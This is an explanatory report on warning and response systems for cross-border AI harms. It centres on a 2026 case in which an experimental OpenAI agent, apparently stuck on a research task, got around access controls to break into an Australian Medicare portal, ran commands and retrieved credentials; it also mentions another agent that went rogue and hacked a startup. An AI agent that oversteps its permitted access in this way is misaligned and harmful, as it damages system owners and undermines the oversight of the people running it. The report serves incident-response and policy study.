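# Early Warning and Rapid Response for Cross-Border AI Harms

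## What cross-border AI harms are and how a warning becomes a response

A harm that an AI system causes or enables is cross-border if it affects people in another country or if no single country can contain it. Early warning means detecting, checking and passing on signs of such a harm while there is still time to reduce it. Rapid response means action that the parties agreed on in advance and that starts within hours or days of a warning. Governments have long had such arrangements for epidemics, nuclear accidents and tsunamis. The arrangements for AI are newer and less complete, and Australia encountered gaps in them in 2026.

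In June of that year, the US company OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not plan to release and that lacked some of the safeguards on its public products. The model worked as an agent, meaning it took a series of actions by itself, such as searching websites, to finish a task. Its task was to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, relays the company's account of what followed. The agent was supposed to rely on published statistics, but it had trouble getting them and found a way into the non-public side of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with figures on Australia's public health insurance. There it ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files to the server.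 OpenAI has found no evidence that it reached anyone's medical records.

This happened at around four or five in the morning on 19 June in eastern Australia (still 18 June in the United States), and nobody in Australia noticed. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the next three months from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. At 2.42 am on 10 September, the team emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, at its address for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff there checked the inbox once a day and saw the message on the afternoon of Friday the 11th. They began to investigate on Monday, confirmed the vulnerability on Tuesday the 15th, and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's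 cyber intelligence agency, the same day. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email. Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Guardian.

The public learned of it on 24 September. In *Press conference* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026), Anthony Albanese objected to the delay and to the use of a public mailbox. The dates mostly support his objection to the delay. Of the 92 days between the breach and the call to his office, up to 54 passed before OpenAI knew of the breach, at least 29 passed between OpenAI's finding and its email, and nine passed inside the Australian government.

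The case was hard mainly because the harm, the knowledge of it and the power to act were in different places. The harm was on a server in Australia, while the knowledge was in OpenAI's records in the United States. Only OpenAI could restrain the model or search its past runs for other victims, and only Services Australia could fix the vulnerability in its own portal. For at least four weeks, people at OpenAI knew about the vulnerability in the government website, but the people who could fix it did not.

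### Three kinds of harm

Harm, knowledge and power come apart in other cross-border cases too, though not always in the same way.

Some harms come from content that spreads across borders. The main example is the election deepfake, which is audio, an image or video that someone has made or altered with AI so that it appears to show something real. A person in one country can fake a recording of a candidate, post it on a platform whose staff work in a second country, and reach voters in a third. The recording is public, but people can't readily see where it came from. The platform can usually take it down faster than any election authority can.

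Other cross-border AI harms come from the use of force. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The people under attack know of the harm at once, but they may be unable to tell from wreckage and witnesses whether software or a soldier picked the target. The attacking army holds the records that could settle the question and has good reason to withhold them.

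The Medicare breach is an example of harm from AI services and agents that act in many countries at once. OpenAI's review found activity at four Australian government bodies, and OpenAI and Anthropic later disclosed comparable incidents elsewhere. The provider of such a service often knows what is happening and can shut the service off. Open-weight models are the exception, because anyone can download and run their files and the maker cannot withdraw them.

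Services can also do harm gradually, rather than in a single incident. Oweke's *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* gives the example of cancer-detection algorithms that were trained on data from high-income countries and keep misdiagnosing patients across the Global South. Oweke argues that the patchwork of national rules makes it harder for governments and companies to settle who is responsible when such harms cross a border. That seems right. Gradual harms also make early warning difficult, because even if a misdiagnosis rate is too high in forty countries, no single event prompts anyone to raise an alarm.

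### From detection to action

There are six steps between the first sign of a harm and any action that reduces it. Different people usually carry out these steps, often in different countries, and each step depends on the result of the previous one.

| Step | Who does it | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | AI companies, platforms, fact-checkers, victims | Logs, posts, network traffic, witness accounts | A suspicion |
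| Verify | Security teams, forensic analysts, investigators | The suspicion and the raw evidence | A finding, with some level of confidence |
| Report | Whoever holds the finding | The finding | A report in the hands of a responsible authority |
| Decide | An office with the authority to escalate | The report and an escalation threshold | A choice between national handling and an international response |
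| Notify | The national focal point | The decision | Warnings to other governments, companies or the public |
| Act | Whoever controls the model, platform, weapon or damaged system | The warning and, ideally, a plan | Removal, shutdown, repair or restraint |

An escalation threshold is the condition under which an incident moves from national handling to an international response. A focal point is the named office in each country that sends and receives warnings at any hour, so that foreign officials and companies know whom to contact.

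Harms go undetected when nobody looks for them. OpenAI had evidence of the June Medicare breach in its own records but looked for it only after another agent had caused trouble. In July the company disclosed that this other agent had gone rogue during a test, reached the open web and hacked a startup, Hugging Face. That incident led OpenAI to review earlier training and testing, and without it the Medicare breach might have stayed unknown for much longer. The Science Media Centre's *OpenAI agent hacks startup by itself* collected expert views on the Hugging Face hack.

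Verification can take too long or reach the wrong result, and in this case it did some of both. OpenAI says it planned to give the agencies a detailed report once it had finished investigating, but now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Even after the wait, its first message was inaccurate. In that email, sent on 10 September, OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to credentials. The fuller account that came with its 28 September apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), included credentials among the things the model had retrieved. A short provisional notice in August, followed by corrections, would have taken little effort and served the agency better.

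When reporting fails, it tends to be because the warning went to the wrong place. Services Australia has a security operations centre that works around the clock, as Information Age notes, but the warning went to an inbox that staff opened once a day. High-level contact did not make up for this. Bot Mutiny relays the Guardian's report that Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September, and that by Marles's account Altman did not raise the matter. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October, and the company conceded that it had mishandled the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) reports that the government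 has since announced plans to make such reports compulsory.

Decisions stall when a report does not reach anyone with the authority to escalate it. The technical staff who confirmed the Medicare vulnerability on 15 September could repair a server and call in the Signals Directorate, but they could not decide what Australia should say to a foreign company or to other governments. The people who could, including the National Cyber Security Coordinator, did not hear about the vulnerability for another four days. The government's inquiry, the *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* (2026) by the prime minister's department (PM&C), calls for stronger information sharing between the technical agencies and the Coordinator.

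Notification between governments can fail even when they have a channel for it. In September 2026 the American and Chinese presidents agreed to create a channel for alerts about serious AI incidents. Two months later neither government had said publicly who would staff it, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. The same article cites Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could misread a technical event as an attack. In the Medicare breach, an agent from one country broke into a government system in another, ran commands and left files behind, though nobody had hostile intent. The two governments were friendly and the breach led to an apology, but the first hours might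 go quite differently between rivals.

Action fails when those who receive the warning have no plan or do not control the source of the harm. Services Australia could harden its portal, but it could do nothing about the model. OpenAI says it has since added network restrictions and wider monitoring to its research. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports that the Australian government ordered departments to review the security of outdated computer systems. Both measures may prevent the next breach, but they came more than three months too late to limit this one.

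### Near misses and false alarms

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. In the same episode, before the agent turned to the Medicare portal, it tried and failed to access non-public medical data held by the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body. The attempt caused no harm, so there was nothing for a victim to report. But the agent was trying to get around access controls to answer a question about skin medicines, which is the kind of behavior its developers most need to know about. If someone at OpenAI had been watching for failed attempts and had stopped the run there, the Medicare breach might not have happened.

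A false alarm is a warning about a harm that does not exist. A checker may label a genuine recording a deepfake, or a security team may mistake a software fault for an attack. The verification step exists to catch such errors. The risk of a false alarm also partly explains the caution at Services Australia, where staff had to confirm that an unexpected email to a public tip line described a real flaw. The share of alarms that are false depends largely on how rare real harms are among the cases people examine.

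Some events do not clearly fit either description. OpenAI's agents found an exposed access key at the Victorian health department and used it to retrieve survey statistics and details of how the reporting system was set up. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of this should have been accessible, since that depends on the agency's policies. Whether to count the event as a breach is therefore partly a matter of the system's rules, so a foreign company cannot decide alone by reading its logs.

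### Warnings about an event and warnings about a capability

The email of 10 September warned about a single event involving a specific flaw on a specific server. Australian agencies had also received more general warnings about what AI systems were becoming able to do. An official advisory in May, which Digital Watch's *Australia warns of serious frontier AI cyber risks* summarises, urged government bodies to patch their software, replace or isolate old systems and prepare for incidents. On 6 July, the Australian Signals Directorate published *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026), which warned that attackers may use AI to find vulnerabilities, build ways to exploit them within hours and target many victims at once, especially through websites. At the time, the directorate did not know that an AI agent had already broken into a government website.

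With a warning about an event, a particular person can see what to fix today, but the warning comes after something has gone wrong and helps only if it spreads faster than the damage. A warning about a trend or a capability can come months ahead, which gives an agency time to replace a whole class of weak systems. But it doesn't include a date for the harm, and no one is clearly responsible for acting on it. It can also be right about the capability and wrong about who will use it. The July guidance referred to malicious actors, but the Medicare agent had none behind it and was working on a research question with too few restrictions.

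### Why a good warning can produce no action

OpenAI's email was late but otherwise a decent warning by the usual standards. In it, OpenAI named the affected page, explained how the flaw worked, said that one of its models had found it, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Yet for several days the email prompted little more than a routine check, because OpenAI had presented it as a notice about a "security vulnerability" and staff followed the agency's procedure for vulnerabilities. Staff could also see from the email that an AI company's model had broken into a government system with no human attacker, but they had no procedure for that. PM&C's review found that the government's incident processes were well designed for malicious cyber activity but not for novel incidents of this kind, and that doubt about whether the event was new delayed attention to its wider implications.

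An organisation can also accept a warning without acting on it. In 2024 a national audit, *Management of cyber security incidents*, found that Services Australia was not well placed to keep its business running or to recover after a significant cyber incident. The audit office, ANAO, records that the agency agreed to ten recommendations. Carrying out all ten might not have prevented the 2026 breach, which involved a hole in a statistics portal, because the audit's finding concerned continuity and recovery. An audit shows where an organisation is weak, but someone must still find the money, set a deadline and choose what to fix first.

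Officials also have a personal incentive to wait, even when waiting is worse for the public. An official who takes a service offline because of a warning that proves false must answer personally and immediately for the disruption, while one who waits another day for more checks seldom has to answer for anything, because most warnings do not end in disaster. A few false alarms in a row strengthen the incentive to wait.

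How a warning becomes a response depends largely on how many resources the action takes and whose permission it needs. On 14 September, Services Australia staff were already working on repairs and hardening the portal, a day before the agency confirmed that the vulnerability was real. The agency owned the portal, the work took few resources, and it would have lost little if the email had turned out to be a hoax.

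## What warning systems for disease, nuclear accidents and tsunamis show

When OpenAI's email arrived, staff at Services Australia had a procedure for software flaws but none for an AI agent that breaks into a government system. Governments have had procedures for epidemics, nuclear accidents and tsunamis for decades. They have agreed who must tell whom and how fast, and some also measure how often they meet their targets in disease outbreaks.

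### Disease

The International Health Regulations, which took their present form in 2005, legally require countries to tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about outbreaks that could cross borders. The WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) contains the text with the latest changes.

Detection begins in clinics and villages, where each country must be able to notice disease or death above the normal level for the time and place. Local staff must pass on what they know at once, and national officials must be able to assess every urgent report within 48 hours. If they find that the event is notifiable, the government has 24 hours from the assessment to tell WHO through its National IHR Focal Point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour. About three days can therefore lawfully pass between an urgent report reaching the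 capital and WHO being notified. The regulations set no deadline in hours for the earlier period, between the first patient and the report reaching the capital, and an outbreak can grow unnoticed for weeks during that time.

Officials decide what is notifiable with a flow chart in Annex 2, the "decision instrument". Governments must always report a case of smallpox, polio from a wild virus, influenza of a subtype new to humans, or severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). For other events, officials answer four questions:

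- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

A government must report an event if the answer to at least two of the questions is yes. Cholera, yellow fever, Ebola and several other diseases always go through the questions, as does any event of unknown cause that could be of international concern. Officials can therefore report a cluster of strange pneumonia cases before a laboratory has identified the cause. Some proposals for classifying AI incidents copy this design. The questions leave a lot to judgement because "serious" and "significant" have no numerical thresholds. The fourth is also awkward for governments to answer, because they may keep quiet precisely to avoid those restrictions.

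For this reason WHO may use reports from other sources, such as news stories or doctors' networks, without waiting for a government to come forward. It must first put such a report to the government concerned, which has 24 hours to reply and share the information it has. As far as practicable, other countries must also tell WHO within 24 hours of finding infected travellers or contaminated goods that point to an outbreak elsewhere. If the government concerned turns down WHO's offer of a joint assessment and the risk is large enough, WHO should share what it knows with everyone else.

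One person, WHO's Director-General, decides whether an event is a "public health emergency of international concern", defined as an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. The Director-General consults the affected country and takes advice from a committee of experts. The country has no veto, because the process goes ahead after 48 hours even if it disagrees. The Director-General then issues temporary recommendations, which governments are free to ignore.

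The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) sets out the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations. Countries must now name a national authority to coordinate their work under the regulations. WHO was previously allowed to share information about an uncooperative country's outbreak and is now expected to. The amendments also add a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that threatens to spread widely, overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies, and that calls for a stronger joint response. They took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025.

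The United States rejected the amendments two months earlier. HHS's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), a press release from the US health department, claims that WHO would gain the ability to order lockdowns and travel restrictions. The amended text doesn't support this, since it defines WHO's recommendations as non-binding advice. But the fear was enough to keep the United States out, and governments that design a warning system for AI could meet the same objection even if they give nobody the power to issue binding orders.

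### The first weeks of COVID-19

*COVID-19* (2021), by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, reconstructs the start of the pandemic day by day. On 24 December 2019, doctors in Wuhan sent a sample from a patient with puzzling pneumonia to a private laboratory. On 30 December, the city's health commission sent hospitals two urgent notices about pneumonia of unknown origin. A Chinese business publication reported on one of them the next morning, and by the end of that day WHO had learned of the outbreak by three routes. Taiwan's disease control centre saw the coverage and emailed WHO to ask for details. WHO's system for scanning public sources picked up a machine translation of the article on ProMED, a website for outbreak reports. WHO's office in China read the Wuhan commission's public bulletin.

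None of these was a notification from China's focal point, which showed the value of the provision for unofficial reports. The next steps took longer. WHO asked China for verification on 3 January and alerted all governments on the 5th. Chinese experts confirmed on 20 January that the virus was passing between people. WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January but was divided over whether to declare an emergency. The Director-General declared one on 30 January, when there were 98 cases in 18 countries outside China.

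The panel thought that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency declaration by 22 January, and that WHO could have told countries to assume from the start that the virus was spreading between people, without waiting for proof. In UN News' *Independent panel finds critical early failings in COVID-19 response* (2021), the panel's co-chair, Helen Clark, allows that detection may have been fast by older standards, "but viruses move in minutes and hours, rather than in days and weeks". The panel acknowledged that it had the benefit of hindsight, and if WHO declared an emergency over every cluster of pneumonia, countries would soon stop paying attention. But assuming as a precaution that a virus spreads between people is less drastic than declaring an emergency, so that part of the criticism seems hard to answer.

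The longest delay came after WHO declared an emergency. Most governments did little until it described the outbreak as a pandemic 41 days later, on 11 March 2020, when there were 118,000 reported cases in 114 countries. The panel called February a lost month. In its view, many governments did not understand the threat or know how to respond, and while the consequences were uncertain, waiting seemed to have fewer downsides than acting. Some Asian countries moved faster, using command structures they had built after the 2003 SARS epidemic.

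### How often countries meet the 7-1-7 target

Pandemics are rare, so ordinary outbreaks better show how often the system works. About half the world's countries have adopted or are moving towards the 7-1-7 target, according to the 7-1-7 Alliance's *How 7-1-7 adoption is shaping outbreak performance in five countries* (2026). The target is for health workers to detect an outbreak within seven days of its emergence and notify the responsible public health authority within one day of detection. The authorities should then complete seven early actions within seven days of notification, including sending investigators, confirming the cause in a laboratory and starting countermeasures. For a disease that is new to an area, the date of emergence is when the first known patient fell ill, which officials usually work out afterwards.

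*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) applied the target to 41 events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. *7-1-7 data insights* (7-1-7 Alliance, 2026) compares outbreaks of vaccine-preventable diseases with other outbreaks. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues, 2026) examined Thailand's outbreaks from January 2024 to June 2025.

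| Source | Events | Detected in 7 days | Notified in 1 day | Responded in 7 days | Met all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bochner and colleagues, five countries | 41 | 54% | 71% | 49% | 27% |
| 7-1-7 Alliance, vaccine-preventable | 109 | 73% | 78% | 39% | 23% |
| 7-1-7 Alliance, other outbreaks | 484 | not given | not given | 60% | 40% |
| Watakulsin and colleagues, Thailand | 1,435 | 85% | 73% | 83% | 50% |

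The rows aren't strictly comparable. For example, officials in the five-country study chose which events to review, while the Thai study covered every eligible event. Still, no group met all three targets more than half the time. Meeting all three is also harder than meeting any one of them. Thailand met each target at least 73% of the time but met all three only 50% of the time.

Surprisingly, the response was slowest for diseases that already have a vaccine. None of the ten vaccine-preventable outbreaks in the five-country study met the full target, and their early response took a median of 31 days. The Alliance blames slow laboratory confirmation and slow starts, and it wants local officials to have emergency money they can spend without waiting days for approval. Across all 41 events, officials began some kind of response within a day in 80% of cases, so the delays were mostly in completing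 the response.

Legal deadlines may help with reporting. Thai law gives health workers three hours to report certain dangerous diseases. For those diseases, 95% of notifications and 99% of responses met the 7-1-7 target, well above the figures for all outbreaks. Detection was on time in only 71% of cases, below the overall figure. A reporting deadline can't speed up detection when the patient hasn't yet seen a doctor. In the 7-1-7 Alliance's overview of 1,680 outbreaks, late care-seeking is the most widely shared cause of delay.

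Fast reporting also gives officials many more alerts to sift through. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 target for timely outbreak detection* reports that officials in South Sudan received 414,057 alerts after August 2023. They verified 7% of them and confirmed nine outbreaks, or about one for every 46,000 alerts. They may have missed outbreaks among the alerts they did not verify.

Measured against the same target, the Medicare breach took up to 54 days to detect and at least 29 days to notify, while Services Australia was making repairs within four days of the email. Notification was the worst failure relative to the target, though it is the quickest step for disease, with a median of zero days after detection in the five-country study. A health worker who recognises measles has a duty to report it and usually loses nothing by doing so. OpenAI had no deadline for reporting, and the incident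 it had to report was embarrassing to the company.

### Nuclear accidents

A large radioactive cloud will cross borders, and neighbouring countries can measure it without anyone's permission. Outbreaks are easier to conceal, and a government can sometimes hide one as long as the patients stay in the country. When reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government told nobody abroad. The rest of the world did not know until 28 April, according to Bowdoin College's *Chernobyl in the News April-May 1986*.

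That morning, an employee's shoes set off a radiation detector at the Forsmark nuclear power station in Sweden. The managers could not find the source and raised the alert level after about an hour. They sent around 800 people to an assembly point ten kilometres away, according to the Kyiv Post. *Airborne gamma radiation measurements after the Chernobyl accident*, from Sweden's geological survey (SGU), confirms that people at first believed the leak was at Forsmark. Then high readings came in from other parts of Sweden and from Finland. Measurements by Sweden's defence research institute, which Jensen and Lindhe describe in *Monitoring the fallout*, ruled out an atmospheric nuclear explosion. Soviet television carried a short announcement that evening.

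Forsmark had its detectors to protect its own workers, but they also gave warning of an accident in the Soviet Union because they register radioactive dust wherever it comes from. The Swedish authorities also had to be willing to report it. A monitoring station at Mikołajki in Poland detected the cloud on the same day, but Poland's communist authorities at first concealed it, as meteorologists recall in Polskie Radio's *40 years on* (2026).

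Governments then wrote a treaty in four months, an unusually short time according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident came into force on 27 October 1986, six months after the explosion. It has 136 parties, including four international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

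The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986; text from the Centre for International Law) requires a state to give notice when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release has crossed or may cross a border in a way that could matter for another state's radiological safety. The state must "forthwith" notify the countries that the release may affect and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body for nuclear energy. The agency then informs the other governments. The first notice need only give the nature of the accident, the time and, where appropriate, the exact place.

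The state must promptly follow up with fuller details, including the facility involved, the known or assumed cause, the character of the release, the weather and the protective measures it has taken or planned. It has to provide these only "as then available" and must add to them as the emergency develops. OpenAI did roughly the opposite in August, when it held back its preliminary findings.

The convention leaves the most important judgement, whether a release could matter to anyone abroad, to the state where the accident happened. It sets no radiation level above which the state must give notice, and it requires notice "forthwith" without specifying a number of hours. If officials decide that a release won't matter abroad, reporting is voluntary, so a near miss that stays inside the plant can remain secret. The treaty also doesn't cover nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear-armed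 states only pledged to disclose a weapons accident that seemed likely to affect a neighbour, though the superpowers also had Cold War agreements about some military incidents.

This treaty does not give the IAEA a right like WHO's to pursue unofficial reports. It requires the agency to pass on the notifications it receives. Silence is risky for a government mainly because instruments in other countries can detect a large radioactive release. A government that hides one can expect its neighbours to discover it within days, and it will then have to explain both the accident and its failure to report it.

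### Tsunamis

Tsunami warning depends on the vibrations from an undersea earthquake travelling faster than the tsunami. The vibrations move through rock at several kilometres per second, while a tsunami crosses the deep ocean at about 700 kilometres per hour. On a coast 1,500 kilometres away, seismometers register the earthquake after about three minutes and the wave arrives after about two hours.

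Seismometers can locate an undersea earthquake and estimate its size, but they cannot show whether it has caused a dangerous wave, because many undersea earthquakes hardly move the water. Tsunami warning centres therefore also use pressure sensors on the seabed, which can detect a change of about a centimetre in the height of the sea above them and send their readings through a surface buoy and a satellite. Tide gauges nearer the shore provide a later check.

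On 26 December 2004, an earthquake of about magnitude 9.1 struck off Sumatra. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Hawaii sent its first bulletin about 15 minutes later, but its staff had underestimated the earthquake, and the bulletin was for Pacific countries. The Indian Ocean had no warning system, and the staff in Hawaii had no list of offices in the region to call. The tsunami reached the nearest Indonesian coast in well under an hour and Sri Lanka and India in about two hours. It killed around 230,000 people. Sri Lanka and India would have had time to clear many beaches, even after the poor first estimate, if someone on the coast had received a warning.

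Governments then built a system for the Indian Ocean under a UNESCO commission, and the number of deep-ocean sensors worldwide grew from a handful to several dozen. Australia, India and Indonesia run centres that send forecasts to a named contact in each country around the ocean. The countries share these forecasts, but each government decides whether to evacuate its own coast.

False tsunami alarms have been common. By a US count, about three in four Pacific warnings between the late 1940s and the end of the century were for waves that did no serious damage. One such warning led to a 1986 evacuation in Hawaii that cost an estimated $30 million or more. Better sensors help avoid unnecessary evacuations. In November 2003, a deep-ocean sensor showed that a tsunami from Alaska's Aleutian Islands was small, and the warning centre cancelled its alert before Hawaii evacuated. But people near the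 earthquake don't have time to wait for deep-ocean readings, so the centre must warn the nearest coasts on seismic evidence alone and accept more errors there.

Even a correct warning can fail to reach the people in danger. Indonesia's meteorological agency issued a tsunami warning about five minutes after the earthquake near Palu in September 2018. The waves reached parts of the bay within minutes, the earthquake had cut power and telephone lines, and the beach had no working sirens. Indonesia's warning buoys had not worked for years because of vandalism and a lack of money for repairs.

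Japan had much better equipment in March 2011, and its agency warned the coast within three minutes. It first forecast waves of three metres in some areas where the sea then rose far higher. The agency corrected the forecast, but many people had lost power and never saw the correction. Since 2013 its first warnings for the largest earthquakes have used words such as "huge" instead of a height, because its early estimates for such earthquakes tend to be too low. That seems a sensible way to issue a provisional warning, because it lets officials admit that they don't know the size of the danger without making it sound small.

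People who know the signs of a tsunami can escape without an official warning. On the Indonesian island of Simeulue, close to the 2004 earthquake, islanders knew from stories about a 1907 tsunami to run uphill when the ground shook hard and the sea drew back. Only a handful of the island's roughly 78,000 people died.

### Which conditions carry over to AI

AI incidents meet only some of the conditions under which these systems work.

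| Condition | Disease | Nuclear accidents | Tsunamis | AI harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Patients, samples | Radiation | Seismic waves, sea level | Logs, posts, wreckage |
| Agreed measurement | Case definitions, laboratory tests | Units of radioactivity and dose | Magnitude, wave height | No common scale |
| Who holds the evidence | Mostly public health services | Public authorities and plant operators | Public agencies | Mostly companies and armed forces |
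| Can outsiders detect it? | Often, once cases travel | Usually, if the release is large | Yes | Public deepfakes, yes; agents and weapons, often not |
| Who might hide it? | The affected government | The responsible government | Nobody | The attacker, the developer or an army |

The administrative parts transfer most easily. Governments can name a contact who answers at any hour, set a deadline for an incomplete first report, and require officials to report strange events before they understand the cause, none of which depends on a physical signal. They can also let an international body start from a newspaper story or a foreign researcher's finding, as WHO did on 31 December 2019. Afterwards, they can measure how long each step took, as health ministries do with 7-1-7, although for AI they would need to agree on when an incident "emerges". The Medicare breach emerged at the moment of intrusion,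 but there is no obvious start date for an incident in which a model gives slightly worse diagnoses in some countries.

The severity of AI incidents will be harder to measure. Swedish and Finnish officials could compare their readings in 1986 because a becquerel is the same in both countries. Two governments that learn of an AI agent running commands on a server have no such unit, and companies may describe similar events differently. Officials can answer Annex 2's questions with words and judgement, which suggests that an exact scale isn't essential, but their answers usually rest on case counts and laboratory results that another country's experts can check.

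Who holds the evidence probably matters more than the lack of a scale. Public agencies run most of the seismometers, and their staff have nothing to lose by reporting an earthquake. OpenAI held the records of the Medicare breach and was also at fault. A company's staff can search such records for an intrusion months later, whereas health officials must reconstruct a first infection from interviews and stored samples. Other countries benefit only if the company searches its records and tells them what it finds.

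Warnings about AI harms also mostly lack the head start that makes tsunami warning possible. A deepfake spreads over the same networks as any warning about it and starts first, so fact-checkers are usually trying to limit harm that has already begun.

Some AI harms are easier to conceal deliberately than outbreaks or nuclear accidents, though governments have hidden those too. The maker of a deepfake can run it through detection software and alter it until it passes, whereas a virus does not change its symptoms because clinics have learned to recognise them. Radioactive dust from Chernobyl reached Forsmark despite the silence of Soviet officials. An army can hide the part software played in a strike just by withholding its targeting records, and no instrument in a neighbouring country would detect it.

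## Detecting election deepfakes and influence campaigns

Anyone who makes an election deepfake has to publish it for it to have any effect, so fact-checkers, platforms and foreign governments can all examine the same file. Detection is still hard because the file alone often doesn't show whether it is genuine. Many voters may also have seen it before anyone checks.

The first signs of an election deepfake or influence campaign come from four sources. Programs called forensic classifiers look for traces of AI generation in a file. Provenance data, such as a signed record or a watermark, shows where a file came from and how it was edited. Analysts can also look past the content for accounts that post in a coordinated way, which may indicate an influence campaign (an organized, deceptive effort to sway opinion). Fact-checkers, campaign staff and voters report suspicious content they come across.

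### Forensic classifiers

Developers build a classifier by training a model on many files that they know to be real or AI-generated. The model learns statistical differences between the two, such as regular patterns in the noise of an image, lip movements that don't quite match the sound, or frequencies that are rare in human speech. It then gives each new file a score, and the user sets the threshold above which a file counts as fake. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine files.

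Ordinary sharing destroys many of these traces. Platforms and messaging apps compress uploads by discarding detail that viewers and listeners are unlikely to miss, and much of the evidence is in that detail. *TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2025) describes a detector that correctly identified an AI-generated image, then classified it as authentic after someone cropped it or lowered its resolution.

In 2020, the winning program in Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge classified about 65% of unfamiliar videos correctly. Later detectors scored much higher on laboratory datasets, which were mostly clear footage of people talking to a camera. Researchers then built Deepfake-Eval-2024 from suspect material circulating online in 2024, with about 45 hours of video, 57 hours of audio and 2,000 images in 52 languages. On a standard measure of how well a tool separates fake from real, open-source detectors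 scored 45% to 50% lower than on older datasets. Commercial tools did better but were still less accurate than human forensic analysts. As anlen and Wojciak note, the open-source tools improved significantly after researchers retrained them on realistic examples. This suggests that much of the weakness comes from the training data, which developers have to replace each time the generators change.

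Since March 2023, the human rights organisation WITNESS has run the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which analyses suspect files for journalists and fact-checkers around the world. WITNESS's *Overview of TRIED* reports that in the force's first two years, some of the most advanced detection tools failed to give reliable results in 36% of cases. Audio recordings made up 64% of the cases, videos 31% and images 5%. The experts analysing the files most often complained of low quality or heavy compression, which they cited in 39% of cases.

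The 36% is not a general error rate, because people send the force files whose authenticity they couldn't determine themselves, which are probably harder than average, and because a tool can be unreliable without being wrong. The figure is still relevant to elections, since an early warning system would send its analysts similar files.

Newer generators have made detection harder. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) reports a sharp rise in suspected AI videos after Google released Veo 3 and OpenAI released Sora 2, which produce longer and more coherent scenes. A fake video of a news anchor discussing a referendum in Ecuador was among the most convincing the force had seen. In Brazil, a fact-checking agency and a university found at least 40 AI-generated political videos and images that went viral between February and June 2026. Detection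 tools frequently missed them, according to the OECD's automated summary, *AI-Generated Political Deepfakes Spread Misinformation Ahead of Brazil's Election* (2026).

Accuracy also depends on who is speaking and in what language. In Cambodia, a leaked recording seemed to show a former prime minister ordering an assassination, and some tools couldn't analyse it because they didn't support Khmer. *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media* (anlen, 2025) describes this case and one from Ghana, where compression and a politician's darker skin left the results uncertain. Bolivian Spanish and Libyan Arabic have caused similar problems. The same software therefore gives less reliable warnings in countries whose languages are rare in its training data.

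Classifiers also raise false alarms. In Georgia, a detector flagged a video that prosecutors were using against protesters, but the manipulation it had detected was some blurring and a red circle that an editor had added to highlight a detail. Journalists in Mexico ran an original photograph and a deepfake through several free detectors. The detectors gave conflicting answers, and one labelled the original as manipulated. The force's experts had better tools and could settle the matter, but most newsrooms don't have access to them.

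### A recording from Bolivia

One of the force's 2025 cases shows how much of the work people still do by hand. Before Bolivia's election that year, a leaked WhatsApp conversation circulated in which former president Evo Morales appeared to be planning to disrupt the vote. The conversation was either important evidence about a leading politician or an attempt to frame him.

Fact-checkers, journalists and human rights groups can submit such files. WITNESS passes them to media forensics specialists, who run their own detectors and explain what they find, and its staff then put the findings into plain language. The pilot drew on about 40 experts from research and business, according to GIJN, a network for investigative journalists. In the Morales case, the experts received a recording of the leaked audio playing on another device, so the file had lost detail twice. The detectors' training data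 also lacked Bolivian Spanish. A linguist and native Spanish speaker studied the rhythm and grammar of the speech and helped to confirm that the recording was authentic.

In May 2026, a Bolivian vice minister presented what he said was a new recording of Morales. Ground News' *Government Presents as Recent an Audio by Evo Morales* reports that fact-checkers at Bolivia Verifica found it to be fragments of an authentic recording from June 2025, possibly the one discussed above, cut and rearranged. They caught the edit by comparing it with the original. A perfect AI detector would have passed the edited version, because every word in it was real.

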